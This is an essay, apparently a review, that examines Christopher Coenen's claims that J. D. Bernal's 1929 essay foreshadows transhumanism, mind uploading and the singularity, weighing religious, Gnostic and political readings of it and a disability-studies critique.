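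In the 1968 foreword, Bernal still considers this the most important part of the book, but admits that he wrote it "too much in Freudian terms" and expects others to replace those terms. In his 2014 articles, Coenen doesn't discuss Freud's role in the essay. This omission makes the church and the old elites look like Bernal's main opponents, whereas Bernal thinks the decisive question is what people will want.

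In 1929 Bernal had imagined scientists withdrawing from the planet, but his politics soon changed. Rose and Rose describe a 1931 draft, "What Is an Intellectual?", in which he argued that intellectuals can't withdraw into their laboratories and that those who oppose fascism must ally themselves with the working class. By 1939, when he published *The Social Function of Science*, he regarded science and communism as natural partners.

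Coenen acknowledges that Bernal tempered his "technocratic fervour" in his more Marxist writings after the 1920s. But he insists that neither Bernal nor Haldane ever gave up the visions, and as evidence for Bernal he cites *World Without War* (1958). He doesn't quote from the book, which Rose and Rose mention as a sign of Bernal's turn towards the peace movement. They do support Coenen's broader point. They find the same themes in Bernal's writing from 1929 to 1964, including unshakeable confidence in what science could do once it was free of capitalism, and they say that in the 1960s he was still writing about the struggle against debility and death.

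The 1968 foreword also partly supports Coenen. Bernal says he has "a great attachment" to the book and finds in it the seeds of ideas he developed throughout his scientific life. But he also says the last chapters, which include the rule of scientists and the zoo, need the most alteration, though he doesn't say what he would change.

### The promises of religion

Coenen observes that even radical leftists among the early transhumanists, like Bernal, imagined far more technical than social progress. He takes this as a sign that they were really responding to metaphysical worries and eschatological needs. In Bernal's case, a simpler explanation is that he thought the social problem was nearly solved. He expected plenty to come "gradually and surely", even if stupidity and selfish interests delayed it for centuries, and he was asking what people would do after that. But that question is itself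 close to a religious one, so this explanation doesn't entirely rule out Coenen's.

Coenen's argument for religious roots begins with Bernal's life. Bernal was an almost fanatical Catholic as a boy and, according to the Werkleitz podcast, also an Irish nationalist before he became a firm believer in communism. He therefore probably knew exactly which doctrines he was replacing, but his religious childhood doesn't show that his book meets a religious need. The subtitle is better evidence. It turns the three traditional enemies of the soul into enemies of the "rational soul", which Bernal proposes to defeat with engineering, surgery and psychology. Coenen thinks the allusion may be mocking, and that Bernal was asking what Christians hope for after death that people couldn't achieve in this world.

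Coenen goes too far, though, when he says that all the major promises of Christianity become imaginable in this way. Bernal offers a home in the heavens and something like immortality, but nothing for those who have already died, and no judgement or forgiveness. If humanity splits, most of the living miss out too. The Russian Cosmists, a more mystical movement that Coenen and colleagues also discuss, held that science had to fulfil every promise of Christianity, including the resurrection of all the dead.

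The essay is only partly hostile to religion. In the first chapter, Bernal says that science is replacing religion, and that the soul's hope of paradise is giving way to hopes for the future of the species. He then calls the modern reformer as unrealistic as the Christian and "less imaginative". Later he says that science, art and religion may fuse, and that religion "clarified by psychology" will go on expressing the desire that drives humanity through the universe.

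On his last page, Bernal explains why even a probable future disappoints us. He says that everyone, even the least religious, secretly hopes for some superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the universe "without their help". He credits these longings with building material civilisation, and asks whether people can direct them towards the future now that they are beginning to see it as the result of their own actions. Coenen calls transhumanism an *Ersatzreligion*, a substitute religion, and here Bernal comes close to proposing that substitution himself.

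Unlike Christianity, the substitute has no final state. Coenen points out that Bernal, after his boldest speculations, always leaves room for progress that nobody can yet imagine. Haldane similarly saw no limit to material progress short of conscious control over every atom in the universe, and perhaps no limit at all to intellectual and spiritual progress. Endless progress also has a political use in Bernal's essay, since his scientific rulers can keep power only by continuing to advance.

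### Gnostics, Blumenberg and the sublime

The Gnostics were religious groups of the early Christian era who generally believed that a lesser god had made the material world and that a divine element in human beings was trapped in it. Coenen calls transhumanists the Gnostics of our times "in a certain sense". Both groups want to free the mind from the prison of the body and then from the larger prison of the earth, and both find it unacceptable that the world came about by accident or through bad workmanship.

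Coenen means the comparison partly as a compliment. The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges thought the Gnostics "desperate and admirable men", and Coenen says he feels a similar astonishment and respect when he reads Bernal and Wells. But he doesn't want anyone to treat transhumanism as a new Gnosticism, or to use the label to frighten people, as he says some Catholics have done. Transhumanists, unlike Gnostics, direct their hopes towards this world and rely on practical technology.

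The likeness is weaker in Bernal than Coenen suggests. Coenen lists the human zoo among the prison images that transhumanists use to justify leaving the earth. In Bernal's essay the earth becomes a zoo only after the scientists have left, so the zoo can't be their reason for leaving. Bernal also finds the body inefficient rather than vile. When he describes the materials of the future, he hopes for a world that will imitate "the balanced perfection of a living body", which is hard to reconcile with Gnostic contempt for the body.

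Coenen explains transhumanism's resemblance to religion with a theory from the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), Blumenberg argued that the idea of progress grew out of actual advances in particular fields, such as science and technology, rather than Christian hopes of salvation. At first it claimed no more than those advances supported. But Christianity had left behind large questions about the meaning and end of history, and people later expected the idea of progress to answer them. It became a claim about the whole of history, including the future, and so was no longer based on experience. Blumenberg calls this overextension. Coenen likes the theory because it lets him take atheist transhumanists at their word. Their thinking is modern rather than Christianity in disguise, but they have stretched it to answer questions inherited from religion.

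Blumenberg's description fits Bernal well. Bernal starts with modest projections, one field at a time, from discoveries already made. In the last chapter he asks what the "effective purpose of the human race" is. He sets aside "For the glory of God" because it would apply equally to the rest of creation, and says he wants a historical and economic answer. His answer is that societies have existed to produce food and comfort. Yet he immediately looks for "a new reason for existing" once everyone has enough, and suggests that humans may come to "live to think instead of thinking to live". No trend in chemistry or surgery could establish such a reason. People used to put this kind of question to priests, and Bernal answers it with a forecast. But he is more careful than Blumenberg's description suggests, because he admits that the forecast may be wrong.

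Coenen uses the idea of the technoscientific sublime to explain why such forecasts fascinate people. He pictures a species marching like an army into a heroic collective future, turning itself into machines as it goes, and thinks Bernal took advantage of the Gothic pleasure in monsters. In the essay, though, Bernal treats the horror mainly as a practical danger. He admits he felt distaste when he imagined the bodily changes, and worries that faster change will provoke stronger reactions, until some crisis gives the enemies of machinery their chance.

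At the end of *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, Coenen calls the technoscientific sublime "the fearful obsession with human self-preservation writ large". This description fits Bernal's idea of a brain kept alive in a cylinder for extra centuries, but not the last stage of his scheme, where humanity may dissolve into light and consciousness itself may vanish, because Bernal shows no sign of fearing that prospect.

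## Does the essay anticipate mind uploading and the singularity?

In print, Coenen exempts cryonics, digital visions and, arguably, nanotechnology from his claim that the old texts foreshadow today's transhumanism. In the Werkleitz podcast, however, he says that Bernal's isolated brain is still a favourite idea of transhumanists, who now call it mind uploading. Bernal knew nothing of computers, but Coenen considers the idea much the same, namely that an individual consciousness can be separated from the human body. If he is right, the exception for digital visions applies only to the technology.

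The claim that the essay arguably anticipates nanotechnology is easier to judge. Bernal expected new materials "made to specifications of a molecular architecture", and thought people would soon be combining atoms for their own purposes. That is a good part of what Drexler promised. But Bernal describes nothing like the tiny self-copying machines that made Drexler's version so attractive and frightening.

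### From a living brain to data

The podcast's description of uploading is too broad, because it would also make Plato a forerunner of uploading. In a passage that Coenen quotes, Plato called the soul a helpless prisoner in the body. The test should be what carries the mind once it has left the body. In uploading, that is a computer, whereas in the first stage of Bernal's scheme it is the same living brain, and nothing is copied.

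Bernal's later stage, in which synthetic parts replace brain cells, comes much closer to uploading. Uploading depends on two assumptions. The first is that a mind doesn't need any particular material, so other parts that did the same work would serve equally well. The second is that a complete copy running elsewhere would be the same person, not just someone very similar. Bernal asserts the first when he says that replacing a cell wouldn't interrupt consciousness. He doesn't need the second, because the brain he describes continues to exist throughout and is never copied.

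The roboticist Hans Moravec later described a procedure that lies between the two. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time, checks that each simulation behaves like the tissue, and then removes the tissue while the patient stays awake. This gradual replacement is quite like Bernal's, and someone who accepts Bernal's claim about single cells will find it hard to say where Moravec goes wrong. But Moravec's patient ends up as a program, which people can store, duplicate and transmit.

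Bernal's people have no backups of their minds, so a bad enough accident would kill even a compound mind. They can't travel as signals either. The closest they come to moving a mind is when a dying member's memories pass into the other members' brains rather than into a separate store.

Coenen's example of the modern version comes from William Bainbridge, a sociologist and science manager who co-edited the American report on converging technologies. In a 2004 essay that Coenen quotes, Bainbridge suggests that people may come to see biological life as an extended childhood before "the real life that follows in cyberspace". They would cross the universe as information in a "star-spanning database" and make new bodies on the way. This childhood closely resembles Bernal's "larval" existence, and both men treat the natural body as something to outgrow. Bernal, however, imagined people travelling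 in starships, which would take centuries or more, rather than as data.

Coenen also says that transhumanism reduces people to their minds and to information patterns. Bernal reduces people to their minds, since for him "it is brain that counts", but not to information patterns. He thinks consciousness may end in the last stage of his scheme, when humanity becomes scattered atoms communicating by radiation. This stage may sound like minds turned into signals, but losing consciousness would defeat the purpose of an upload.

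### The cybermind and the waking universe

Coenen thinks Bernal's hierarchy of minds foreshadows the "cybermind" visions of Moravec and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. He quotes neither, so it's hard to know which passages he has in mind. The likeness is in the organisation, since a large intelligence consists of specialised parts, some of which supervise others. But Bernal's complex mind is made by joining the minds of people, who keep some individuality and share each other's feelings. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky was explaining how one mind could arise from simple processes that have no minds of their own.

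The comparison with Kurzweil works better, up to a point. Kurzweil writes that once we "saturate the matter and energy in the universe with intelligence", the universe will "wake up" and become conscious, and that this is as close to God as he can imagine. Bernal also expects humanity's descendants to colonise most of the stars and rearrange them for their own use, and Coenen is right that this ambition is far older than Silicon Valley.

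Bernal wants the stars for their energy. In "Synthesis" his future minds organise their machinery "not for production but for discovery". They study the universe, but it never starts to think. He also thinks distance favours separate minds, so he has no real equivalent of Kurzweil's single God.

### Acceleration without thinking machines

The essay already contains several parts of the singularity idea. In its first chapter, Bernal criticises prophets who stop at a static utopia "in despite of all evidence pointing to ever increasing acceleration of change". Later he says that the bodily changes he forecasts will probably follow each other "with increasing frequency". He also thinks we can foresee only so far, mainly because the sciences affect each other at unknown rates. He gives another reason, closer to the modern one, that the psychology of a fully mechanised being "must remain a mystery"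 to us. Vernor Vinge also thought that people couldn't foresee what minds greater than their own would do.

Bernal also describes a kind of self-improvement. He expects transformed people to take control of the medical profession quickly and to direct the machines that operate on everyone after them, so the people who have gained new abilities decide on the next round of changes. Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity allowed for something similar. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from very close links between people and computers, as well as from computers that became intelligent by themselves. Bernal fits the first of these possibilities fairly well.

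Bernal's essay doesn't anticipate I. J. Good's version of the singularity, in which a machine more intelligent than any human designs a still better one. Bernal's machines carry out what brains decide. He says people would use artificial life as an aid and that it would be "not allowed to evolve freely except for experimental purposes", but he doesn't consider what might happen if an experiment succeeded. The reason he gives for the restriction is speed rather than safety, since evolution takes a long time and "there is no need to wait for it".

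The lack of computers can't fully explain this gap, because the idea of machines replacing humans was already available to Bernal. The novelist S. Fowler Wright published his story *Automata* in 1929, the same year as Bernal's essay. As *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts, Wright's machines reproduce, learn to design their own offspring and finally replace the human race. The Victorian writers Samuel Butler and George Eliot had already given similar warnings.

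Bernal didn't take up the idea later either. In his 1968 foreword, three years after Good's paper, he names the electronic computer and the laser as two recent triumphs of physics, but mentions only the computer's use in guidance and communications. The foreword is very short, and he says he has only touched on some of the new developments. Still, he had a clear opportunity to connect computers with his artificial brains, but he was more excited about the double helix.

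Bernal also differs from most singularity writers in how fast he expects change to come. He says the replacement of natural life might be as "gradual and imperceptible" as its first appearance on earth. He also thinks progress might stop. In the chapter on the devil, he suggests that there may not be enough first-class minds for the hardest problems, and that humanity's high point "may be closer than we think", if it hasn't already passed. His closing complaint about people who wait for a superhuman event would also apply to anyone who expects machines to perfect the universe.

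### Who read Bernal

In *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, Coenen offers no evidence that Kurzweil, Moravec, Minsky or Bainbridge had read Bernal. They may have, but people who share the wish to escape death and know some neuroscience could easily arrive at similar schemes without him.

Science fiction is the most likely connection. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* says that Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the essay's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), and that writers drew on its models for decades, "some knowingly, some ignorant of this small work". Bernal's ideas therefore circulated without his name, but a story about brains in machines isn't by itself evidence of a debt to him. Coenen adds that the spokesman for progress in Wells's 1936 film about the future was modelled on Bernal. In the final scene, this character declares that humanity must choose between "all the universe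 or nothing".

Space enthusiasts provide better evidence. In 1972 the physicist Freeman Dyson gave the Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College in London under the essay's title, and developed the idea of living in space by proposing trees that could grow on comets. A few years later the American physicist Gerard O'Neill promoted large space colonies, and one of the designs became known as the Bernal sphere. The name shows that people in O'Neill's circle knew the essay, though it doesn't prove that he got the design from Bernal.

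Coenen (2017), in the conference abstract *Transhumanism: A Progressive Vision of the Future or Liberal Capitalism's Last Ideological Resort?*, treats the L5 Society, which campaigned for such space colonies, as part of the early American transhumanist movement. Drexler found some of his first supporters among the same enthusiasts. Bernal's globe therefore plausibly links him to organised transhumanism, but much less connects his brain cylinder with uploading.

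Coenen also thinks that the classic dystopian novelists, and the Christian writers C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien, were largely responding to the visions of Wells, Haldane, Bernal and their allies. If so, those visions had a large indirect influence, since far more people have read *Brave New World* or *The Lord of the Rings* than Bernal.

Coenen has some good evidence that novelists were responding to the group as a whole. Aldous Huxley originally meant *Brave New World* as an attack on Wells's utopias and borrowed from Haldane, and Lewis attacked Haldane in his fiction. The evidence that they were responding to Bernal's essay is weaker. Charlotte Franken's *Man's World* (1926) and Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We* (in English by 1924), both of which Coenen names, can't be replies to the essay because they are older. Lewis comes close to Bernal in *That Hideous Strength* (1945), where a scientific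 institute keeps a severed head alive with machinery, although he could have got that from reports of the experiments on dogs. Tolkien is the most doubtful case, since Coenen says only that one can read his trilogy as a critique of such visions.

The essay has since become part of the history of the singularity anyway. *The Flesh*, an Author Wars database entry, lists Bernal's chapter on the body among the contents of *Digital Rapture: The Singularity Anthology*, which shows that modern editors recognise him as a forerunner.

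### Other ancestors

Historians who begin elsewhere get a different idea of transhumanism. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a leading transhumanist, traces it to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. He includes Haldane and Bernal, but as later contributors to a long tradition of using reason to improve human life. His history makes transhumanism look like a continuation of medicine and education, while Coenen's makes it look like a plan to replace humanity. On this point, Bernal supports Coenen's view much better than Bostrom's.

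Another possible starting point is Julian Huxley, who, as Coenen says in the podcast, defined the concept of transhumanism in the 1950s. Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, believed that humanity had a duty to develop further. But he described the goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which is almost the opposite of calling normal man a dead end. He matters to the history of the word and of the eugenics that accompanied it, but his ideas lead less directly than Bernal's to minds in machines.

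Russian cosmism is a more serious rival. In the conversation he and colleagues published in 2024, Coenen says the Bolsheviks rejected the movement. He says Leon Trotsky dismissed it as bourgeois mysticism, though Trotsky also hoped people would one day overcome their biological limits. Cosmists still remained active for some time. According to one story, which Coenen says he couldn't confirm, the commission responsible for Lenin's body considered trying to revive him.

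The cosmists hoped to raise the dead, which would mean rebuilding people whose brains no longer exist. That is closer to uploading than anything in Bernal, because it assumes that a person can return in new material after the old body has gone. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian multimillionaire, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to transfer personalities to a "non-biological carrier". The group also seeks a dialogue with the world's spiritual traditions, and it would fit into a Russian history of transhumanism at least as easily as into Coenen's British one.

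### An old agenda in new companies?

Coenen uses the parallels to argue that companies such as Google still follow an agenda that British writers worked out at the height of the empire and after the First World War. In his view, today's transhumanists talk about individual choice, but their ideology has collectivist foundations. He adds that its story of salvation through technology has served British imperialism, communism and now "digital capitalism".

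Coenen has plenty of evidence that technology companies like these ideas. Google hired Kurzweil, and its co-founder Larry Page looked forward to an implant that would give you the answer when you thought about a fact. In 2008 Intel named its annual developer forum *Countdown to the Singularity*. These examples show enthusiasm, and perhaps some strategy, but not that the companies inherited an agenda. Page's implant would give individual customers answers without requiring them to share anyone's memories or feelings.

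A shared vision doesn't prove a shared ideology, and Coenen's own argument strengthens this objection. If imperialists, revolutionaries and technology companies can all use the same story, it seems to have no fixed politics. Bernal, who was not yet fully a Marxist when he wrote the essay, is a good example.

Coenen can avoid the contradiction if "collectivist" only means that the story's hero is the human species. Haldane was a collectivist in that sense. According to the podcast, he thought that ordinary people must learn that their highest duty was to help artists and scientists, and that an individual's value was negligible compared with humanity's cosmic destiny. Kurzweil's waking universe may be collectivist in this sense too. But a billionaire who pays for research into his own survival is not obviously serving the species, and a story about the whole species has no bearing on who should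 own the machines.

In the podcast, Coenen draws a sharper contrast between then and now. He says that since 1989 people have come to see merging humans and machines into a collective as a nightmare, while the idea of strengthening individuals for competition has returned, for instance in cyberpunk fiction. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that collectivism still lies underneath.

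Coenen answers that the collective has come back in a perverted form in Amazon's warehouses, where the company turns workers into appendages of its machines and keeps them only as long as they cost less than robots. He compares this with Aleksei Gastev, the Soviet pioneer of scientific work management, who also wanted people to become parts of one great machine. Gastev's plans, however, included training, better education and better food, and were meant to benefit society as a whole. In the 2024 conversation, Coenen says of the warehouses that algorithms are bringing back the misery of Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*.

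The example is effective as a criticism of working conditions, but it is weak evidence for a link with Bernal. Chaplin's 1936 film needed only an assembly line. Factory owners had been fitting workers to machines long before anyone proposed a compound mind, and a warehouse worker following instructions from a scanner isn't sharing thoughts with anyone. If anything in Bernal's essay anticipates the warehouse, it's probably the laboratory that resembles a factory and employs more and more routine workers.

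Coenen is more cautious in the 2017 abstract. He asks whether transhumanism is a progressive vision or liberal capitalism's last ideological resort, and says the answer depends on the kind of society people want to realise it in. This seems better than looking for one hidden ideology. On this view, Bernal and Google could share a picture of the future while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

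### Why more ability?

At the end of *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, Coenen criticises a belief that both sides share, that more ability is always better. He takes his criticism from Gregor Wolbring, a disability scholar based in Canada, who argues that societies are organised around the abilities they expect people to have. Ableism is the practice of ranking people by such abilities. Wolbring predicts its "transhumanisation", in which the enhanced body will become the new norm and everyone without enhancements will count as disabled.

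In one example from the 2024 conversation, a driver without legs can no longer refuel alone once petrol stations stop employing attendants, although nothing about the driver has changed. Wolbring compares having no legs with having no wings, which we don't consider a defect because we have aeroplanes. Coenen concludes that a society should make sure wheelchair users can go everywhere and shouldn't press them to wear artificial legs. He also wants people to be able to refuse implants and still live as equals.

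This criticism applies to Bernal more directly than the one about collectivism. His first mechanical man is a physiologist with a broken neck, whom others might well have given up on, and Bernal imagines him living a full life with the help of machines. Wolbring might approve of that. But within a few paragraphs Bernal makes the patient the standard and treats everybody with a working body as an evolutionary dead end, which is the reversal Wolbring predicted.

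Coenen doesn't reject technology in the body altogether. In the conversation he mentions the engineer Kevin Warwick, who used implants to share bodily sensations with his wife. Coenen says he would find it most exciting to use technology to extend sympathy, perhaps even to share pain. Bernal had hoped for something similar from his compound mind, in which "feeling would truly communicate itself". This part of Bernal's scheme has the least to do with performance, and Page's implant doesn't include it.
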